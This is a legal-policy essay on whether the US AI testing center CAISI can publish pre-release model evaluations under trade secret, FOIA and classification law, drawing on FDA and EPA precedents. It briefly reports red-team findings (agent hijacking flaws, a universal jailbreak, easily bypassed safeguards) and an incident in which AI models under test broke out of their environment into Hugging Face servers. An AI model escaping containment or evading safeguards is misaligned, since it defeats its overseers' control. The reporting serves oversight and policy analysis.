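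In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic themselves published findings from government tests of their systems. OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a browser and other software on the user's behalf. The flaws could let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic wrote that American and British testers had got past its safeguards in several ways, including a "universal jailbreak", a single method that works on many forbidden questions. It said it had redesigned part of its defenses in response.

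The Trade Secrets Act isn't a problem when a developer publishes a finding itself, but the developer chooses what to disclose. Both companies described flaws that they had already dealt with, which reflects well on them and gives attackers little help. A developer has much less reason to announce that its model crosses a danger threshold, particularly if customers also pay for the dangerous ability.

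The British institute has also published results without naming the models. In May 2024 it reported on five models from major developers and identified each only by a color. Readers learned that the safeguards on all five were easy to bypass with prompts, but not which company had made which model. Leaving out names hides a developer's identity better when the group of models is large. If CAISI described one unnamed model from one of its five partners, rivals could probably guess whose it was.

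NIST's news page for the center lists no later report devoted to a single American model. The count of 40 is hard to compare with this record because it may include several tests of one model and it covers some Chinese models. But American developers release new versions every few months, so many of the models CAISI tested privately have probably gone on sale since. Scores for the public version of such a model very likely fall outside both Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act. If CAISI still withholds them, the reason is either a promise it made in an access agreement or its own preference.

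### Reports on Chinese models

CAISI has been far more open about Chinese models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that they trailed American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that censorship in their answers could create risks for users. In May 2026 CAISI published a second evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, but put it about eight months behind the leading American models.

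CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to test V4 Pro or publish the results, because it is an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. DeepSeek gave CAISI nothing in confidence, so publishing the results broke no promise of confidentiality. The Trade Secrets Act is hardly an obstacle either, because outsiders with enough computing power can repeat the tests, as they could in the hearing-aid case.

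The reports on Chinese models also contain findings about American ones. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the model to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in overall ability and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. Both American models had been on the market for months. CAISI evidently saw no legal difficulty in publishing how capable they were, and could presumably publish a full report on either one unless an access agreement prevents it.

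The nearest real counterpart to the danger finding in the test file concerns Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) within about two weeks of the model's launch. Its wording suggests that Moonshot had not yet released the weights when they wrote it. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. So CAISI will quickly publish a short, specific warning about a named model's dangerous behavior, at least when the developer is not one of its partners.

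| Model | Release | Government publication | How testers got the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Anthropic) | October 22, 2024 | US–UK report, November 2024 | Access agreement |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 5, 2024 | US–UK report, December 2024 | Access agreement |
| DeepSeek models | Before the tests | CAISI evaluation, September 2025 | No agreement needed |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By April 2026 | CAISI evaluation, May 2026 | No agreement needed |
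| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 16, 2026 | CAISI report, July 8, 2026 | No agreement needed |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 16, 2026 | US–UK assessment, July 2026 | No agreement needed |

### The June 2026 pause

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. It identified Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction, and linked the pause to fears that people might use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. When asked about the report, a White House spokeswoman told the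 Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

The reported instruction was a policy decision and did not concern trade secrets. The officials who gave it could withdraw it without asking a company or a court. It was also not grounds for denying a FOIA request, since an agency needs an exemption to do that.

But if an employee ignored the instruction to stop publishing and disclosed information the Trade Secrets Act already covers, the instruction would make it easier to prove the knowledge that *Wallington* requires. It doesn't bring any new information within the Act.

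Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) supported a role for the National Security Agency (NSA) in assessing models, but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He cited the two DeepSeek evaluations as examples of useful publications. They are also among the easiest to publish legally.

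CAISI resumed at least part of its publishing within a month. The GLM-5.2 report is dated July 8, and the Kimi K3 assessment followed later in July. NIST also lists draft guidance on measuring "uplift", or how much an AI system improves what a person can do, and an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14. None of the evaluations listed since June covers an American model. Either the instruction never applied to Chinese models or officials soon lifted it for them.

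Even the reports on Chinese models may have become narrower. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary in August about CAISI's latest evaluations. Citing press reports, he said that CAISI had left out findings on propaganda and censorship, although the administration's AI Action Plan had directed it to study those subjects and publish "as appropriate" (Khanna, 2026). He asked why officials had blocked CAISI's reports, and whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. If CAISI has such findings, trade secret law can't explain why it left them out, because they describe how publicly available models answer questions.

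### The lawsuit over the review framework

Officials rarely explain in public why they are withholding a record about AI testing, but they had to in *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, a FOIA suit over the second voluntary track, which national security agencies run.

The dispute began on August 3, 2026, when an unnamed White House official told Axios that the administration had finished the framework for reviewing models before release. The official would not describe the framework, saying that the fact that documents are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

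Four days later Protect Democracy sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for it. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a program launched in July through which companies and the government coordinate fixes for software flaws.

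Protect Democracy asked for faster handling, which FOIA allows when a requester mainly works to inform the public and the subject is urgent. On August 17 the cyber director's office replied that it would need more than the usual 20 days because it had "limited resources" to search. Protect Democracy treated that as a refusal and appealed the next day. The Treasury and the export control bureau did not answer the request for faster handling within the ten days the law allows, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in federal court in Washington on September 1.

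Protect Democracy argued that the records would lose their value within weeks, because developers kept releasing new models under rules that outsiders could not see. It compared the government's secrecy with the response to a July incident in which AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent organizations that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. The public had a detailed account of a serious failure about six weeks after it happened because OpenAI had agreed to outside scrutiny.

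CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. In a joint report to the court on September 15, the two sides agreed that Protect Democracy would drop its request for lists of participating companies and narrow the rest to four categories: the framework's text, the terms given to companies in GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying "trusted partners" with early access to models, and records of the legal authority for both programs.

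The government's answer of October 30, on behalf of all four agencies, withheld all 30 records it had found. Its index listed the following, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026):

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
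| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners (emails and one Commerce Department letter), June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The dates show that officials were clearing trusted partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The government cited only the draft executive order as the legal authority for the two programs, and it listed nothing it described as terms for GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6.

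Protect Democracy would not obtain any test scores even if it won its lawsuit completely. It wanted the rules and the names of the participants, and it told the court that it was not seeking classified information, including the benchmarks and the thresholds at which a model comes under review. A request for CAISI's scores would have to go to NIST, which is not a defendant.

### How well the claimed exemptions fit

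Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order to protect national defense or foreign policy. The main order on classification, Executive Order 13526 of 2009, requires an official to identify damage to national security that disclosure could cause. The information must also concern one of several listed subjects, including weaknesses in infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction, and technology that bears on national security. In the October letter, the government predicted "grave damage".

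That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which Protect Democracy took to mean that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps officials had classified only parts of the document. FOIA would then normally require them to release the rest, but the government told Protect Democracy that it could not separate any releasable parts. Or officials may have classified the document later. The 2009 order allows an agency to classify a document after someone has requested it, but a senior official must supervise the decision for each document. Protect Democracy can argue both points, though an anonymous remark to a reporter probably won't bind the government, and judges usually defer to a sworn explanation of harm to national security.

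Officials may normally share classified information only with people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. A judge could ask whether everyone who received the 28 messages to companies met those conditions.

Exemption 5 protects communications within and between agencies that a court would not make the government hand over in an ordinary lawsuit. The government relied on three privileges:

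- The deliberative process privilege covers advice and drafts from before a decision, so that officials can argue frankly.
- The attorney-client privilege covers confidential legal advice.
- The presidential communications privilege covers the President's decision-making and the advice that he and his close advisers receive, and can extend to final documents.

The deliberative process privilege fits the draft executive order well. The draft predates the signed order by nine days, and according to the index it includes discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on what the law allows. The privilege fits the framework less well, because it protects advice about what the rules should be, and the framework contains finished rules. The remaining option for the framework is the presidential communications privilege. In 2013 a federal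 judge in Washington rejected a similar claim over a presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had distributed it widely outside the White House. Protect Democracy alleges that the administration gave the framework to selected AI companies. If it did, the framework may not count as an internal communication, in which case no privilege would protect it.

The Exemption 3 claim looks weaker still. It rests on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to report cyber threats by protecting them from liability. The Act requires agencies to withhold any "cyber threat indicator" or "defensive measure" shared with the government under it, and expressly cites Exemption 3. An indicator is information that describes or identifies a threat, such as a software flaw or a way around a security control. If a developer reported that its model had found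 a serious flaw in a bank's software, the Act would probably keep that report secret. But officials wrote the framework themselves, and a trusted partner's name is neither a threat indicator nor a defensive measure. The government would have to show that the records repeat something a company had shared under the Act.

When Protect Democracy sued, the statute was due to expire on September 30 unless Congress extended it. The expiry date probably doesn't affect the case, because all 30 records are older and the statute still protects information that the government obtained under it before any expiry.

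The government has a better claim under Exemption 4, which it invoked only for the 28 messages, on the grounds that companies' customer lists are confidential. Protect Democracy could cite the Federal Reserve case in response, because nobody was a trusted partner until the government approved it, just as no loan existed until the Federal Reserve Banks decided to lend. But a name in one of these messages identifies a developer's customer, and the developer supplied that information. A court in Washington would probably accept the claim for names that have stayed private. The claim would be harder to defend for a partner that has announced its own early access, or for the parts of a message that identify nobody.

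### Classifying a test result

Exemption 1 matters more to test results than this lawsuit suggests. As Budd noted, the NSA's director decides when to share results from the classified cyber benchmark with developers and researchers. Some of CAISI's own tests may also take place in classified settings. Results from the benchmark or from those tests could stay secret even if the developer wanted them published.

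The questions and methods in the test file (item d) are the most obvious candidates for classification, especially questions about weapons. Officials could also classify the measured scores (c) and the danger finding (e) if they could explain the harm that disclosure would do. A list of the networks a model can break into, for example, might help an attacker choose targets. A general statement that the model is dangerous would be harder to classify on that basis, though officials might argue that other countries could use it to decide which model to steal. The government normally couldn't classify the weights and the in-house scores (a and b), because it can classify only information it owns, produces or controls.

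A tester who leaks a classified finding risks up to ten years in prison for each offense under the Espionage Act, the main law on leaks of defense information, compared with up to one year under the Trade Secrets Act for leaking a trade secret. An official with the right authority can declassify a government finding without asking the developer, but no official can waive a company's trade secret. Classifying a result is therefore largely a policy choice for the administration as a whole, although everyone below has to treat it as law.

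The 2009 order also prohibits officials from classifying information to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, so they could not lawfully classify the danger finding just to protect a developer's product launch. But if they declassified it before the model went on sale, the developer could still argue that the Trade Secrets Act barred officials from publishing it.

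## What officials can publish under present law, and how a developer can stop them

Officials who want to publish CAISI's danger finding can try several routes under existing law, but most of these delay publication or require them to leave out detail.

### Consent and facts already public

The simplest way for officials to publish is with the developer's consent. The Trade Secrets Act has no express exception for consent, but a company that agrees to publication is no longer keeping the information private and would have a weak case if it then sued. The 2024 reports on two American models were probably published with consent. A developer can't consent for anyone else, so if the test file names a customer with early access or contains tasks licensed from another firm, those companies keep whatever protection they have.

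Consent to publishing a finding of danger before a launch is most useful if the developer gives it in the access agreement, before anyone knows the result.

Officials may also repeat what the developer has published. Once the model is on sale, CAISI can run its own questions on the public version and publish those scores, without relying on anything it learned in confidence. CAISI would be wise to keep the records of this test apart from those of the confidential one. But the public version has its safeguards on, and scores from it come too late to warn anyone before launch. Leaked facts are less safe to repeat than facts the developer has published. If a newspaper prints a rumored release date, an official who confirms it removes rivals' doubt about it.

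### Grouped results and general warnings

CAISI could publish an average score for several developers' models, or a list of scores without names. The Trade Secrets Act shouldn't cover a figure that reveals nothing about any one company, but with only five partners, it is hard to guarantee that a figure won't reveal something about one of them.

Suppose CAISI has tested five unreleased models, which solved 71, 64, 58, 52 and 45 percent of its hacking tasks, and has told each developer its own score. It publishes only the average, 58 percent. The developer whose model scored 71 can work out that the other four averaged just under 55, but not which of them did well. If only two developers had taken part, with scores of 71 and 45, the average would also be 58, and each could calculate the other's score exactly. Updating the figure is even riskier. If CAISI adds a sixth model and the average rises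 to 60, any reader can work out that the new model scored 70, because the total has risen from 290 (five times 58) to 360 (six times 60).

Statistical agencies commonly refuse to publish a figure that covers fewer than three companies, or one that a single company dominates. CAISI could adopt a similar rule, but the most useful fact about a group of models is often the highest score, which always belongs to one model. If CAISI announced that the best of five models could break into a well-defended network, readers would suspect that the model came from whichever developer they already thought was ahead, or from the only one with a launch coming up.

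Officials could issue a general warning without publishing any scores. CAISI could write that AI models due on the market within months will be able to break into well-defended networks, and that hospitals should fix known flaws now. The Trade Secrets Act probably doesn't cover such a warning, because it describes the state of the technology rather than one company's operations, unless readers know that only one such model is due. Officials could lower that risk by basing the warning on models already on sale and the trend in their scores, but they would then have to leave out the new evidence that prompted it. Customers also couldn't use a general warning to decide which product to avoid, and outside researchers couldn't check it.

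### A regulation

A regulation could authorize publication over a developer's objection. Under *Chrysler v. Brown*, it would need a basis in a statute that contemplates such rules, and CAISI would have difficulty finding one. NIST's main statute lets the Commerce Secretary make regulations needed to carry it out, and in 2021 Congress gave NIST further work on measuring AI systems. Neither provision mentions publishing companies' secrets. The government could argue that a measurement laboratory has to publish its measurements. But under *Chrysler*, even a power to require companies to provide information may not be enough to authorize publishing it, and CAISI has no such power and relies on developers to take part voluntarily.

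Issuing a valid rule would also often take a year or more, because the department would have to publish a proposal, invite comments and answer them. A substantive rule then normally can't take effect until 30 days after publication. Developers could read the proposal and hold back their models before the rule took effect. The rule also would not lift the separate ban in the CRADA statute.

### Disclosure to Congress

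By its terms, FOIA is "not authority to withhold information from Congress". The Justice Department takes "Congress" to mean either chamber or a committee, usually acting through its chair, and treats an individual member like any other requester. On that view, neither Ted Budd nor Ro Khanna could have demanded the test file, because Budd is one senator and Khanna was the senior Democrat on a committee with a Republican majority.

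The Trade Secrets Act is less clear, because it has no exception for Congress. The closest precedent, *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), favors disclosure. An oil company tried to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving a House subcommittee the company's estimates of its natural gas reserves. A statute barred the commission from making trade secrets public, but the D.C. Circuit held that giving the estimates to the subcommittee would not make them public, and that judges should presume committees will act responsibly. The Trade Secrets Act more broadly forbids disclosure "in any manner", so CAISI's lawyers would want a written request from the chair, or a subpoena, to cite as their authority. The same court has held that giving a record to Congress does not waive a FOIA exemption, so CAISI could still withhold the record from other requesters.

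The committee then decides what to release. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress and their aides from lawsuits and prosecution over legislative acts. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court applied it to a senator who had read from the classified Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting and put them in the record. A member who read the danger finding aloud at a hearing should have the same protection. But the Court held that the clause did not cover the senator's arrangement with a private publisher, and in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) it held the same for another senator's newsletters and press releases. Under *Doe v. McMillan* (1973), officials who print and distribute a committee's report to the public do not always share its members' immunity. A member therefore takes less legal risk by putting the finding in a hearing record than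 by posting it on a website.

House rules require a committee's consent before anyone releases evidence it took in closed session. A minority that wanted to publish the finding might have to persuade the majority, and CAISI couldn't make either side publish it.

### The FDA's refusal letters

In 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ended a long-standing practice of secrecy without a new statute or regulation. When it can't approve a drug, the agency sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. It had treated these letters as confidential unless it later approved the drug, which left companies to describe their own rejections. In a 2015 study, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases reflected only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, about 14 percent, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *An Incomplete Response*.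 In 2010 an FDA task force had proposed publishing the letters, but industry objected and the agency didn't act.

The FDA began in July 2025 by posting more than 200 complete response letters, all for drugs it had since approved and most of them already public (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). On September 4 it posted 89 more that it had sent since 2024, for applications that were pending or withdrawn. It promised to publish future letters soon after sending them, and said it would redact trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details but not the companies' names.

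The announcement cited Executive Order 14303 as legal support. The order directs all agencies to release data, analyses and conclusions that they expect to have a "clear and substantial effect" on important policies or private decisions. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, also suggested that the letters contained the agency's own thinking, according to Arnold & Porter's *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law And Tradition* (2025).

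Neither argument would justify releasing a secret. An executive order can't lift a statutory ban, and this one exempts releases that the law prohibits. The D.C. Circuit's 2023 decision on Boeing's records also undercuts the claim about the agency's own thinking, because an official's analysis can still reveal what a company submitted. The FDA's case therefore depended on its redactions. If they removed everything the law protects, only the agency's own rules barred it from publishing the rest.

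Those rules were a serious obstacle. *CRLs Today, (Potential) Lawsuits Tomorrow*, by Dickos, Butler and Wicks, points out that under a 1985 regulation the FDA will not disclose even the existence of an unapproved application. Publishing a letter with the company's name on it breaks that rule, however much of the text the agency blacks out. Arnold & Porter, a law firm that advises drug companies, also found the redactions inconsistent.

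In April 2026 another law firm, Covington & Burling, petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. The firm had counted 127 letters for unapproved applications in the FDA's database, at least 36 of which revealed applications that nobody had publicly disclosed, according to Dickos and Butler (2026), in *CRL Release Update*. Covington said that in almost half of the letters the FDA had not redacted the substance of the deficiencies. It argued that the releases violated FOIA, the Trade Secrets Act and the FDA's regulations, and that the agency had not explained its change of policy. It also objected that rivals could now learn for free what the applicant had spent months and a lot of money finding out.

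The FDA paused the releases that month and resumed them on July 10 with a batch of 14, Fierce Biotech reported. By November it appeared to have stopped again (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). It had also planned to propose a rule in October that would end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*). Under that rule it would still redact trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Before he left in May, Makary asked Congress for explicit authority to publish what the letters contain, according to Fierce Biotech. The planned rule and the request to Congress suggest that the FDA may have been unsure of its legal position.

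CAISI would start with some advantages over the FDA. It seems to have no regulation against revealing that a model exists, and its staff take their own measurements, whereas FDA reviewers mostly assess data that companies send them. Executive Order 14303 applies to CAISI as well. But an AI developer can stop submitting models, while drug companies must deal with the FDA however open it becomes, because they can't sell a drug without its approval. Redaction would also help CAISI less, because the danger finding is a single sentence that becomes only a general warning without the model's name. A long FDA letter can still be informative after several paragraphs are removed.

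### Notice, objection and a lawsuit

If someone requests the finding under FOIA, the developer will probably hear about it before the requester gets an answer. Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in June 1987, tells agencies to notify a company before they release records that may contain its confidential commercial information, and to consider its objections. Nobody can enforce the order in court, according to the text published by the Reagan Library (1987), but it required each agency to adopt regulations. The Commerce Department's regulation, 15 C.F.R. 4.9, covers NIST and therefore CAISI. The current version, in eCFR's *Confidential commercial information*, works like this:

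- The developer marks the material it considers confidential when it submits it, or within a reasonable time. The marking expires after ten years unless the developer justifies a longer period.
- When a request arrives, the department sends the developer a written notice by certified mail or similar means, with a description or copy of the material.
- The developer has seven working days from receipt to object, or ten if the department grants an extension. It must identify each portion it wants withheld and explain why Exemption 4 covers it. If it doesn't reply, the department assumes that it has no objection.
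- If the department decides to release the material anyway, it sends its reasons and waits another seven working days, or ten if it granted the extension.

The department can skip the notice if it has already decided to withhold the material, if the material is officially public, or if another statute requires its release. The developer should keep secrets out of its objection, because the objection may itself be open to a FOIA request.

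The regulation applies to information that the department obtained from a company "directly or indirectly". It is debatable whether that includes a score that CAISI's own staff measured, as it is under Exemption 4. But the department must also give notice when it has reason to believe that the exemption "may" apply, so a cautious FOIA office would write to the developer while the courts leave the question open.

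The wait before release gives the developer time to file a reverse-FOIA suit, which asks a judge to set the decision aside as contrary to law, usually because the release would violate the Trade Secrets Act. The judge normally reviews the agency's record rather than holding a new trial. The Ninth Circuit approved that approach where an agency had given notice, considered the company's objection and explained its decision in writing, according to *Basic FOIA References*, part of an archived Justice Department guide. The developer's main chance to put evidence before the court is therefore its written objection to the agency, which it may have only seven working days to prepare.

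To block the release while the suit continues, the developer would ask for a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction. It would have to show that it is likely to win and likely to suffer harm that a later judgment couldn't repair, and the judge would also weigh the government's and the public's interests. The developer could easily prove irreparable harm from the release of weights or unpublished in-house scores, because no court can make them secret again. Its main complaint about the danger finding would be lost customers, and the government could answer that hospitals need the warning. That answer won't help if the judge thinks the Trade Secrets Act forbids the release, since courts see little public interest in letting an agency break the law. The result would depend mainly on the disputes over Exemption 4 and the Act.

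### When CAISI publishes without a request

None of the notice rules applies if CAISI posts the finding on its own initiative. Under the executive order, an agency must notify a company when the company's information "becomes the subject of a FOIA request", in the Department of Justice's words, and the Commerce regulation has the same trigger. The FDA also gives companies notice and a chance to object when someone requests their records, but it didn't do so before posting the refusal letters. Capricor, whose muscular dystrophy therapy the FDA had rejected, said it had received no warning, according to Fierce Biotech. The petition asked the FDA to give companies ten days to contest a release and written reasons if it overruled their objections, BioSpace reported.

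The developer can still sue to stop publication, whether or not anyone has requested the record, but it has to learn of the plan in time. After publication, a judge could order CAISI to take the page down, but that would do little about copies already made, and the Administrative Procedure Act does not provide for money damages. A developer that wants advance notice needs a clause in its access agreement that guarantees it.

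If CAISI published without first notifying the developer, it might mistakenly reveal a secret that the developer would have spotted at once. It would also have no record of the developer's objection and its own reply to show a judge, who would then have more reason to hear the evidence afresh.

Suing could hurt the developer too, by revealing that an unannounced model exists, unless the court agreed to seal the case. Dickos and Butler noted the same problem for drug companies, which would find it tricky to hide an application's existence while suing in public.

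### Whether a finding could appear before the model

Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their launch schedules should allow for the June executive order's access period of up to 30 days.

Suppose CAISI has access to a model for 30 days starting March 1, 2027, and the developer releases the model to the public as soon as that period ends. CAISI's staff write the danger finding by March 12, and a FOIA request arrives that day. The department sends each letter on the next working day, and each takes two days to arrive. Everyone meets the shortest deadlines in the Commerce regulation.

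| Date in 2027 | If someone requests the finding | If CAISI acts on its own initiative |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Access begins | Access begins |
| March 12 | Staff write the finding; the request arrives | Staff write the finding |
| March 17 | The developer receives notice | |
| March 19 | | CAISI publishes after a week of internal review |
| March 26 | Last day to object | |
| March 31 | The developer learns that its objection failed; the model launches | The model launches |
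| April 9 | CAISI releases the finding | |

In this best case, the requester gets the finding on April 9, nine days after the launch. CAISI would still be on time, because that is the last of the 20 working days FOIA normally allows for an answer. With the longer ten-day periods, the release would come on April 19. To release the finding on launch day, the department would have to get its notice to the developer by March 11 and deliver its answer on the day the objection was due.

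In practice, requests usually take far longer. The backlog of FOIA requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025, and the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. The government took 84 days to refuse Protect Democracy's request for the review framework.

The developer could add to the delay by suing. If it won a temporary restraining order on April 9, the order could normally last 14 days, or until May 7 if the court extended it for another 14. A preliminary injunction could then keep the finding secret until the case ended.

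If CAISI acted on its own initiative and the access agreement allowed it, CAISI could publish 12 days before the launch. A 30-day review period like the one in NIST's consortium agreement would delay publication until April 11. A review of five working days would end on March 19 and would not delay publication, but it would give the developer time to go to court. A 14-day restraining order issued on March 19 would last until two days after the launch.

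The developer in the test file gave CAISI more time by handing over its model two months before the planned release. If access began on March 1, the model would launch at the start of May, about three weeks after the earliest FOIA release. Even a requester could see the finding before the launch if CAISI met every deadline and the developer didn't sue.

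## How existing statutes override trade secret protection

Congress has several times let an agency publish what companies regard as their secrets, usually because a product could hurt people who had no way to check it. A provision that permits or requires disclosure despite trade secret protection is called an override clause. An official who follows one should be safe from the Trade Secrets Act, because the disclosure is "authorized by law" in the strict sense used in *Chrysler*. The official doesn't need the company's consent and doesn't have to argue about who produced a score. None of the clauses below was written for AI models.

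### Test results that a company can't keep secret

To sell a pesticide in the United States, a company must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit studies of its effects on people, wildlife and soil. The studies are expensive, and a rival could use them to get its own product approved, but Congress opened them to the public in 1978. The current text, in OpenJurist's *7 U.S.C. § 136H*, makes public all information on the "objectives, methodology, results, or significance of any test or experiment" on a registered pesticide, along with its effects on living things and its behavior in the environment. The clause applies no matter who ran the test, so the dispute over scores that government staff measured would not arise.

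Manufacturing processes stay secret, as do the identity and quantity of inert ingredients (the ones that don't kill the pest) and the methods for measuring them. The EPA Administrator can release this information after finding that disclosure is necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk. The company gets 30 days' notice before the release and can ask a court to block it. The Administrator can shorten the notice to as little as 10 days if the risk to public health is imminent and substantial.

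Congress also exempted information obtained under the pesticide law from the Trade Secrets Act, and created a narrower crime that covers only what the clause keeps secret. To protect companies from overseas and multinational competitors, it required anyone who wants to inspect the data to affirm, now on a standard EPA form, that they won't pass it to a foreign or multinational producer. Monsanto still challenged the clause as a taking of its property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

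An environmental group, the Northwest Coalition for Alternatives to Pesticides, later asked the EPA to disclose the inert ingredients of several weedkillers. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington held that the clause's exceptions did not by themselves make those ingredients secret. The EPA still had to show that they were trade secrets or confidential business information.

The clause covers only pesticides that are or were registered. A similar rule for AI models would allow their scores to be disclosed only once the models launch, when the Trade Secrets Act is no longer much of an obstacle.

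The law on industrial chemicals applies earlier. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the EPA normally may not disclose information that falls within FOIA's Exemption 4 if the company has properly claimed confidentiality. But the ban does not cover health and safety studies of a chemical that is already on the market, that the law requires someone to test, or that a company must notify the EPA about. New chemicals usually fall into the last group before anyone sells them. The EPA may not cite Exemption 4 to refuse a FOIA request for such a study, so Congress has both removed the ban and created a duty to release. Formulas and other details that reveal how a company makes the chemical remain protected, as do the proportions of a mixture.

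A company that claims confidentiality under this law must also state that it has a reasonable basis to expect substantial competitive harm from disclosure. The Supreme Court dropped the competitive harm requirement from Exemption 4 in *Argus Leader*, but it still applies here because Congress wrote it into the statute.

For years, companies submitted studies of a chemical's dangers while claiming that the chemical's name was a secret, so readers learned that something was toxic but not what to avoid. In 2010 the EPA announced that it would review these claims and expected to reject most of them. In June 2011 it published the names of more than 150 chemicals that had appeared in 104 studies. Publishing the danger finding (item e in the test file) without the model's name would resemble the earlier practice.

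The Clean Air Act, at 42 U.S.C. 7414(c), makes the records that the EPA collects under it public unless a company shows that they would reveal methods or processes entitled to trade secret protection. Even then, the agency can't withhold "emission data". The clause doesn't define that term, but an EPA regulation does. For products not yet on the market, the regulation counts information as emission data only as far as the EPA needs it to announce whether the source meets a standard. The public learns whether the product passed, but the measurements can stay secret. The danger finding is similar, since it states which side of a threshold the model falls on.

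A strong duty to publish can lead an agency to collect less. When the EPA began requiring large facilities to report their greenhouse gas emissions, it also asked for inputs to its emission equations, such as how much raw material a plant had used. In 2010 it proposed to treat these inputs as emission data. Companies objected that rivals could work out their costs and output, and in 2011 the agency postponed the deadline for reporting the inputs. In 2014 it adopted software that calculates emissions from a facility's most sensitive inputs and runs checks without giving the EPA the inputs. The EPA could have compelled companies to submit them, whereas CAISI depends on consent and would probably lose information sooner if it had to publish everything it received.

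### Disclosure after a finding of danger

The chemicals law also requires the Administrator to disclose otherwise protected information, including formulas and manufacturing processes, after deciding that disclosure is necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk, "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". After making that decision, the Administrator can't withhold the information to spare the company a financial loss.

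The EPA normally gives the company 15 days' notice, but it need not give any if it must act against imminent and substantial harm. In the earlier timetable for a model launching on March 31, 2027, the developer received notice on March 17. Fifteen days from then would end on April 1, a day after the launch, so officials could publish before the launch only under the exception for imminent harm.

Companies sometimes disclose information before an agency has to decide whether to override their secrecy claims. In January 2014 a storage tank in West Virginia leaked a coal-washing chemical into the Elk River, and about 300,000 people were told not to use their tap water. Federal health officials relied on unpublished studies by the manufacturer, Eastman Chemical, to estimate a safe level. Eastman at first treated the studies as proprietary, then released them itself within weeks. The leak was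 the kind of emergency the override is meant for, but it doesn't show how willing the EPA would be to use the override against a company that refused. In 2016 Congress added a separate duty to give protected information to doctors and first responders who request it in an emergency.

The vehicle safety statute, 49 U.S.C. 30167, makes exceptions to the Trade Secrets Act. The Secretary of Transportation may publish protected information that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) obtains under the vehicle safety law after deciding that publication is necessary to reduce accidents, deaths and injuries. For defects, the Secretary must disclose information that he decides will help with warning owners and repairing their vehicles. Other trade secrets stay protected. The statute doesn't require notice to the manufacturer, although NHTSA's regulations provide for it.

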